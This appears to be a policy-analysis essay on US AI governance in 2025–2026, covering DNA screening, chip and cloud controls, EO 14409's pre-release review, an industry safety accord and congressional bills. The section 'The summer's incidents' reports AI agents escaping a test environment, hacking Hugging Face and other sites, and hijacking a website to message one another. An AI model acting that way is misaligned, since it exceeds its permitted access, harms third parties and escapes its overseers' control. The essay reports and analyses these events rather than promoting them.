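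At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States signed the declaration this time, along with China and Britain. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration, which contains no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, gives a later total of 91. Nobody revived the thresholds, though companies made new voluntary pledges on other subjects. The companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, as Fortune (2026) describes, and to improve how they evaluate models in different languages.

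The New Delhi summit shows that a new host was not enough to bring thresholds back, and that the United States would return to the summits when they required nothing of it. It does not settle the argument, because India cared more about access to AI than about catastrophic risk.

The most likely explanation is that the ministers and their French hosts missed the deadline, and American hostility then discouraged anyone from setting another. Switzerland, which is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, could still set one. It also mattered who was responsible for the work. Britain pays for the scientific report and coordinates the network, and UN staff support the panel, so somebody would have had to decide to end each of them. Work on the thresholds could lapse without such a decision because 28 signatories shared responsibility for it and had no secretariat.

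The United States also seems to object more to multilateral bodies than to cooperation itself. Seven months after voting against the UN panel, the Trump administration agreed to an alert channel with China. A threshold from those talks might have a better chance in Washington than one from a summit. The two governments will need at least one threshold, because they have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

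## Proposals recast as security or competitiveness

Rivalry with China brought the Trump administration back to talks on AI incidents and gave several older safety proposals a new justification at home. DNA screening returned with stronger enforcement than it had under Biden, and some controls on AI chips survived. Identity checks on foreign cloud customers did not return, although they had been a security measure from the start. Federal work on discrimination and misinformation mostly ended, and the work that remained used the same terms with different meanings.

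A proposal can keep its title but lose its substance. One way to check is to compare the versions from before and after the change on who must act, what they must disclose, whether the duty is binding, and which risks it covers.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had called for in EO 14179, brought together the new language. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed it on July 23. Its 28 pages contain more than 90 recommended actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. These are instructions and suggestions for federal agencies, which McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* describes as "nonbinding policy goals".

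Most of the AI Action Plan is about removing regulation, building data centres and selling American technology abroad. The law firm Steptoe noted in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the phrase "AI safety" appears nowhere in the plan. But under the heading "AI Safety By Another Name?", Steptoe also pointed out that many of the field's usual subjects had returned as matters of national security.

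Model evaluation was one of the proposals recast as a security measure. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, welcomed the warning in the White House's AI Action Plan that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". The White House was concerned about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and it assigned much of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Biden's Executive Order 14110 had addressed the same risks, along with models that evade human control.

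That last worry partly survived in the plan's section on interpretability, control and robustness. Safety researchers want interpretability, which is research into why a model produces the output it does, partly to catch models deceiving people. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the White House wanted it because the armed forces cannot rely on a system they cannot predict. The plan proposed a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, called this "great to see" and hoped the programme would also cover interactions between AI agents, which industry neglects.

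AI incident response became part of cybersecurity policy. The White House asked agencies to add AI to the playbooks they already use for computer intrusions and to share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems. The voluntary practices that NIST and CISA issued in October 2026 carried out some of these requests, none of which would require developers to report anything.

On biosecurity, the Trump White House went further than Biden. It wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and to enforce this requirement instead of relying on the suppliers' assurances.

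In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, ARI, which had welcomed CAISI, praised policies that "increase oversight" and called the opacity of AI models "a serious national security risk". This is partly right, because a DARPA grant funds the same research whether the justification is safety or national security. But "oversight" overstates what three of the four proposals would have done, since only DNA screening would have put a duty on anyone outside the government.

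### DNA screening

The White House science office had issued its first screening framework in April 2024 to carry out Biden's order. Suppliers attested that they followed it. *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary posted at the time, lists their main duties as checking customers and sequences, reporting suspicious orders to the FBI, and keeping records. Suppliers chose their own screening software. They had to check every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) for dangerous sequences, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

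The centre's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* said that federally funded buyers would probably have to start checking their suppliers on April 26, 2025. Nine days after that date, Trump signed EO 14292, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. The order was mainly about risky experiments on pathogens. Its title is *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, so the word "safety" was evidently still acceptable in policy on laboratories.

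That July, ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) urged Congress to write the requirement into law to prevent "policy whiplash between administrations". Companies have little reason to pay for screening if the next president may abolish the rule. The president had ordered the old framework replaced, but the White House then missed its own deadline by 15 months, leaving suppliers without a replacement in the meantime.

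The new policy finally appeared on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains how it works:

1. A supplier that wants federally funded customers must verify who they are and screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more.
2. It has to use screening software that NIST has tested. NIST also maintains the list of dangerous sequences and will try to get past the screeners and suppliers itself.
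3. The screener reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports concerns it cannot resolve.
4. A benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
5. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

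The main gain is in enforcement, since NIST can now catch careless suppliers, which under the 2024 framework could attest to their own good practice. The 50-nucleotide limit is a smaller advance, because the 2024 framework was already due to lower its limit from 200 to 50 in October 2026.

Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks even 50 may be too long, because someone planning an attack could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them up. His objection appears with others in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), a Chinese report that draws on the journal *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worries about the machines already in laboratories, because the policy covers new machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that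 NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly.

The largest gap, which Biden also left open, is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders. NTI quotes a line in the policy that expresses hope for its "applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the policy provides no way to achieve this.

DNA synthesis screening had unusually good support. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes this to a "rare convergence" of national security concerns in both parties, together with industry backing and several biosecurity incidents. Researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter for mandatory screening in June 2026, and HEAL Security's *Open Letter* calls the idea "both pro-AI and pro-safety". The proposal needed little rewriting as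 a security measure because its supporters had always wanted to stop someone from building a weapon.

Even so, the policy won't take full effect until October 2027, almost two and a half years after buyers were first due to start checking.

### Chip controls

The AI Diffusion Rule suggests that a security rationale does not necessarily protect a proposal, because the rule had one from the start. Biden's officials issued it in January 2025 and called it "necessary to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as the risk-data company Kharon reported. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most countries could import limited numbers, and China and other adversaries could not buy them. The rule also contained the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export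 Controls*. These applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

Trump's Commerce Department announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and had offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. The text stayed in the regulations for the time being. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explains that the department had only told its officials not to enforce it. Commerce later prepared a replacement but withdrew the draft in March 2026.

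Officials reviewed the chip limits and dropped them for stated reasons, so those limits count as defeated. The controls on model weights are closer to stranded, because neither of the Commerce Department's two reasons has much to do with stopping a foreign government from obtaining an American model's weights. When the department restricted Anthropic's new model in June 2026, it had to use its general export powers case by case.

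The administration kept older controls on selling the best chips to China but loosened them too. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Security and competitiveness conflict over chip sales, since security is a reason to withhold the chips and competitiveness is a reason to sell them, but Trump's AI policy usually presents the two together as though they were one aim.

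Members of Congress have tried to avoid that choice by targeting smugglers, whom no exporter defends. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make companies verify where their exported chips are. The White House also suggested exploring this idea in the Action Plan. The version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give Commerce a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can detect illegal diversion, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" at the time (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

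Commerce could choose among inspections, statements by the companies, and location signals from the chips. For the last, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because the network may have been busy.

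Rehman, a blogger who makes no claim to legal expertise, sensibly objects that the bill calls the inspections "periodic". An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why inspectors of nuclear sites rely on short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. In mid-November, senators were considering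 adding this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the Commerce Department will get some information about where American chips are, which was also a purpose of the cluster reports in Biden's executive order. But those reports were meant to cover large clusters in the United States, while the act covers only exported chips.

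### Cloud customers

A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them from an American cloud provider. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that these providers and their foreign resellers identify their foreign customers by collecting and verifying names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and certify every year that they were doing so. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to tell the department.

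The identity checks came from an executive order that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers to avoid being traced. Biden's EO 14110 added the reports on AI training. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the reports but left Trump's in place, so Commerce could have finished the identity checks without mentioning AI.

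Few proposals needed less recasting than this one, yet it did not advance after Trump's regulatory freeze. Cloud companies had warned that the paperwork would drive foreign customers to competitors abroad. That objection fits the administration's general dislike of burdens on American exporters, though Commerce never gave it as a reason. Trump's staff did not publicly attack the proposal. It is formally dormant, but no official is working on it, so its position is nearly the same as that of a stranded proposal.

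Two weaker measures address part of the same problem, but neither gives the government a record of who is training which models. When Commerce dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned companies that they might need a licence if they knew their chips would train models for Chinese military or weapons programmes. This encourages providers to ask questions, but the requirement depends on what a provider knows, so one that doesn't ask may be less likely to need a licence. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreign access to restricted chips over the cloud.

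### Standards as a way to win markets

A technical standard is an agreed way to build, describe or test something. Standards for AI can cover how to measure a model's error rate or what its documentation should contain. They are usually voluntary, but a regulator or a large buyer can require them, which gives an advantage to companies that already meet them.

Biden had told the Commerce Department to promote AI standards abroad, and NIST published a plan for doing so in July 2024. That plan called for standards that were useful to industry and took account of their effects on society. The Action Plan starts with commercial aims. In its introduction, the White House argued that the country with the biggest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Under the Action Plan, NIST would help develop national standards for fields such as healthcare, energy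 and agriculture, and measure "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks".

In the plan, however, the White House blamed slow adoption of AI in important industries partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that does not know how to judge a model's risks, for example, will put off buying it. On that view, good safety standards also help sell AI, which is close to what Biden's Commerce Department said about trust. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* similarly introduces work on preventing misuse by describing what synthetic DNA contributes to American biotechnology.

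Recasting these standards did little to weaken them, since they had never been binding, but it changes which risks are addressed first. An agency that sees standards as a way to win customers will start with the risks customers ask about, such as whether a model used in a hospital makes mistakes. Risks to people who don't buy the model, such as loan applicants it turns down, will come later.

### Discrimination and misinformation

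Much of the Biden-era agency guidance on hiring and tenant-screening software depended on the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a practice that disadvantages one group without good reason can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm. Suppose a hiring program passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, below the 80% that federal agencies have long used as a warning sign. An investigator can then ask the employer to show that the test is necessary for the job. Without the doctrine, the investigator has to prove intent, which software doesn't have.

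In April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He had already revoked the 1965 order on discrimination by federal contractors, which was the basis of the Labor Department's AI guidance for them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had also taken its own AI guidance off its website. The discrimination statutes remain, so a rejected applicant can still sue. By April 2026 the Justice Department, which had previously advised on algorithmic discrimination, had joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on it.

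The Trump administration rejected work on misinformation just as openly. In an order on his first day back in office, Trump accused the previous government of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for censorship.

The administration objected to the aims of this work and said why, so the work is better described as defeated than as abandoned. The lack of a security version is only part of why these subjects disappeared, since a disinformation campaign by a hostile state is a standard security threat. Officials rejected the principle behind the guidance without testing whether the guidance had reduced discrimination.

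The Action Plan applied the same view to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023 that many companies use to organise their own checks. Congress had requested the framework in a law passed at the end of Trump's first term, and revoking EO 14110 did not affect it. The White House told NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" but set no deadline.

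Read literally, the instruction is narrow. NIST would have to delete the framework's advice that organisations give weight to diversity in the teams that manage AI risks, but it could keep fairness, "with harmful bias managed", as one of the seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The plan did not mention NIST's 2024 companion guide to generative AI, which has whole sections on harmful bias, false information and environmental impact, but a cautious official would still be unlikely to expand any of them.

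The White House reused some of the earlier vocabulary, with "bias" now meaning political slant and "misinformation" meaning foreign propaganda. It wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an order to that effect on the day the plan came out. It also asked CAISI to study Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". CAISI later stopped publishing even those findings.

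OMB's April 2025 memorandum on the government's own use of AI kept protections for people affected by "high-impact" systems, including those that decide who gets a job, housing or public benefits. Agencies must still test these systems, assess their effects and offer people a way to appeal, but their duties to look for discrimination are weaker than under Biden. OMB justified the memorandum as a way to promote innovation and public trust, which suggests that a rule about everyday harms could be recast in those terms when somebody wanted to keep it.

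### People, data and authority

The table sets the old and new versions side by side.

| Proposal | Who must act | What they disclose | Does it bind? | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening, 2024 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Suspicious orders | Through grants, on the supplier's word | Misuse of dangerous sequences |
| DNA screening, 2026 | The same, plus makers of screening software | Flagged orders, from screeners and suppliers | Through grants, with testing and penalties | The same |
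| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Exporters of chips and model weights | Details needed for licences | Yes on paper; never enforced | Military use, weapons, cyberattacks |
| Chip Security Act, 2026 | Chip exporters | Whether chips have been diverted | Only if Congress passes it | Smuggling, chiefly to China |
| Cloud checks, 2024 | Cloud providers and resellers | Foreign customers' large training runs | No, only proposed | Foreign cyberattacks |
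| Cloud guidance, 2025 | Companies that know of a forbidden use | Nothing routine | Only through existing export law | Chinese military and weapons programmes |
| AI standards, 2024 | Nobody | Whatever a user of the standard chooses | No | Safety, security and effects on society |
| AI standards, 2025 | Nobody | The same | No | Security, reliability and barriers to adoption |
| Bias guidance, 2024 | Employers and landlords | Nothing new | Through older statutes | Discrimination, intended or not |
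| "Ideological bias" rule, 2025 | Developers selling language models to agencies | Documents the agency asks for | Through contracts | Political slant |

People who favour recasting argue that it keeps staff, data and legal authority in place. An office that survives under a dull name can return to a neglected subject when opinion changes, while a closed one takes years to rebuild. The best example is NIST, which kept its specialists in testing and biosecurity, so the White House could assign it the DNA standards in 2026. CAISI's return to the problem of agents escaping control is another example.

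This argument was not enough to advance the cloud proposal. Commerce still had the staff and Trump's 2021 order, but apparently no senior official wanted to use that authority.

Critics of recasting object that the new rationale determines which risks count. In the table, the risks covered stayed the same only for DNA screening. Their range narrowed for chips and cloud computing, the focus for standards moved towards customers' concerns, and the bias work changed subject altogether. This supports the critics, although the bias guidance would probably not have survived however its supporters had described it, because the administration opposed its purpose.

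The proposals that fared best served both national security and the industry's own interests. A security threat alone was not enough to save the Diffusion Rule or the cloud checks, which were aimed at foreign adversaries but would have cost large American companies sales. DNA screening was also aimed at attackers, but the major American suppliers wanted a law covering the whole market because firms that screen were losing business to firms that do not.

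Recasting DNA screening has not made it much harder to cancel. It is still an executive policy, NIST's part in it depends on funding, and another president could order another revision. Members of both parties have introduced bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, that would put screening into law. NTI wants Congress to merge the bills, extend them to every supplier regardless of customer, and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

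## Pre-release review returned in 2026: stranded, or only delayed?

In June 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's EO 14110, Trump invited AI developers to give federal officials early access to their most capable models. In September, six companies promised him they would hire outside auditors. Both steps were voluntary, but by December members of Congress had drafted bills that would let the government stop a release, a power Biden had not claimed in his order. Pre-release review therefore looks delayed rather than stranded, although the compulsory federal reporting that Biden ordered has not returned.

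### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described it as having "unprecedented cyber capabilities". A hospital's security staff could use such a model to find and fix flaws, and a criminal could use it to break in through the same flaws. Whoever gets it first has the advantage, so the government had a practical reason to want access before the model's public release.

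Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to that announcement, most visibly among Trump's officials. They had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as then taking an "outsized" role in AI policy. It also notes that the Commerce Department had signed agreements earlier in the year for CAISI to test frontier models before deployment, so the White House already had something to build on.

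Anthropic was an awkward partner for the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* recounts that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and that the two sides went to court.

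### The signing Trump called off

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on planes, the White House canceled it.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, who had already left his White House post, had called him the night before or that morning (accounts differ). Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* also cites Politico's explanation that the top chief executives could not come and would have sent deputies.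 One of Frazier and Rozenshtein's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and saw the order as "something doomers wanted".

The order also had supporters on the right. Bessent's faction wanted Trump to sign it. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives had written to ask him for mandatory testing of the most advanced models.

Accounts disagree about whether the May draft made review mandatory. Trump called the draft a "blocker", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Mentat's *The 90-to-30 cut* (2026) claims that officials made the scheme voluntary, and added a clause against licensing, only when they rewrote the order for June.

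The May draft already described the framework as voluntary and contained the same clause against licensing, word for word, as the signed order. The only substantive change was a cut in the maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also found the two versions "nearly identical".

### EO 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Its first section credits the industry's success to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but concedes that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called this a notable departure for a deregulatory administration. The administration presented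 it as a continuation of its existing policy. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), boasted again of having eliminated Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

In Section 2, on the government's own defences, Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches.

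Pre-release review is in section 3, which gave officials 60 days to do two things:

- Under 3(a), they had to build a classified benchmarking process for models' cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision.
- Under 3(b), they had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

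Federal testers can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release, counted from the release to partners rather than the release to the public. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone on October 1. Testers could start on August 2, 60 days before the public gets the model. Under the May draft, they could have started on June 3. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gives testers its model one day before partners get it has also taken part.

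Section 3(c) rules out reading "this section" as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Mentat overstates this by describing it as a bar on ever making the preview mandatory. The clause limits what officials can do under section 3 of this order, but it does not take away their powers under other laws, and it cannot bind Congress.

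In section 4 Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main hacking statute covers intentional access, so it would be hard to use against a company whose model broke into a computer without anyone asking it to, as happened several times in the following months.

The NSA's benchmark measures what a model can do, so it could catch a small but dangerous model that Biden's compute threshold would miss. But outsiders cannot check the test because it is classified. Testers can also only run it once a model exists, so the government gets no notice of planned training runs. And the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

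Even people who supported the order worried about testing capacity. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said that developers had recently released six models in three months. If each model had stayed with the testers for the full 90 days in the May draft, the testers could have had all six at once. With 30 days each, they would have about two at a time.

The law firm Jones Walker argues that the shorter period is a "tell" that officials did not see the review as a real safeguard. If they had, the firm says, they would not have cut its length by two-thirds to please people who thought it hurt competitiveness.

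 The firm's stronger objection is that the government can look at a model under this framework but has no "ability to say no".

The 60 days ran out on August 1. On August 4 the White House met with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies to review the framework. It planned to show the details only to companies that might take part, according to *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Fortune, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

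### An export licence for one model

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed EO 14409, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before distributing its new model to the public. It acted under export-control law, which did let it refuse permission. Representative Liccardo's letter to Lutnick about the requirement is stronger evidence for it than the passing mentions in commentary. One such commentary, BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability*, attributes the controls to concern about the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models.

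Section 3(c) did not prevent Commerce from demanding a licence, because Commerce was acting under a statute and not under the order. So within two weeks the administration had both promised not to use its new framework for licensing and demanded a licence under a separate law.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this on May 26, writing that without a settled process, the White House would respond to the next serious cyber threat with whatever it could put together under pressure. They quoted Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called the existing back-channel arrangements "opaque and essentially lawless". Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes the June decision harder to interpret, since the company was suing the government and could reasonably wonder whether officials would have treated a friendlier developer the same way.

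### The summer's incidents

In July, a group of cooperating OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. More disclosures followed. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI models had hijacked a German website in May and used it as a message board for one another, and that company officials had known for weeks before Reuters revealed it on September 4. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident. By the end of September, the list of targets included government websites.

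These incidents exposed a gap in EO 14409. The order offered the government a look at a model shortly before its release, on the assumption that the danger begins at release, but the models in these cases did their damage during testing.

Members of Congress proposed legislation quickly but were slow to vote on it. On July 23 the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran presented the AI Kill Switch Act, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as a reaction to the incident. The Senate then stayed in recess until September 14. Two days after it returned, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies sent its leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and no override of stronger state laws. Republican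 senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The companies acted before the government did. Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" in early September but signed a safety agreement by the end of the month.

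### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company appears as xAI in some accounts and SpaceX in others. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign.

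Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
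2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers much more than EO 14409. It applies during training, includes biological and chemical risks, and, in its wording on unintended hacking, again covers part of the third danger in Biden's order, a model that evades human control. The outside auditor also goes further than the pledge companies made at Seoul in 2024. But at Seoul they promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below a threshold, and none of the four layers sets a level of risk at which a company has to stop.

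The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change the White House presented as the start of an era in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

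### The SI Force sets dates

In early October the White House announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reproduces the timetable.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
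|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance |

The dates make it easy to check whether a company has done what it promised, at least for the first three items, but they are little help in judging how well it has done it. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and the auditors have no deadline for their findings, so a company could hire a firm on December 31 and receive no findings for a year. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there are also no penalties for lateness.

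The Justice Department added some indirect pressure on the same day. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), federal prosecutors will use new guidance to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI, and officials highlighted independent testing and controls on agents. A company that skipped its audit might therefore fare worse in an investigation. This incentive is much weaker than a legal duty because it matters only once prosecutors have another reason to investigate.

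### The bills before Congress

The most detailed federal proposals are based on the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft included rules for frontier models, a voluntary federal testing programme, disclosure of AI-related mass layoffs, and a three-year override of state laws on model development. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the override.

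On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. Co-sponsor Scott Peters said the "window to get AI policy right is closing" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

The July bill used Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counted later substantial modifications towards it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The bill also tied coverage to how much a developer spends on AI research, which would cover well-funded start-ups whose low revenue exempts them from most of the state laws. Private "independent verification organizations", licensed by CAISI, would audit developers, and each violation could cost $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's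 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, an industry group, was worried about companies' trade secrets.

ARI had the opposite worry, because the July bill left the decision to release a dangerous model to its developer. The bill would also have overridden state laws immediately and permanently, although the market in private auditors would take years to develop. In November Trahan addressed some of these concerns with a revised bill that let states go further than the federal rules. It also added a category of catastrophic risk covering recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) links the urgency of that month to evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic and OpenAI. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised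 bill.

Two rival proposals appeared within weeks. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and have since released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised oversight of the "most advanced--and most dangerous" development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with the revised FRONTIER Act.

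| Bill | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Binding federal standards | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Private auditors licensed by CAISI | The developer decides, on ARI's reading | No | Overridden |
| FRONTIER, November | Independent verification organisations | The federal government | No | Kept |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval | Yes, through a licence | Kept |
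| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Yes | Kept |

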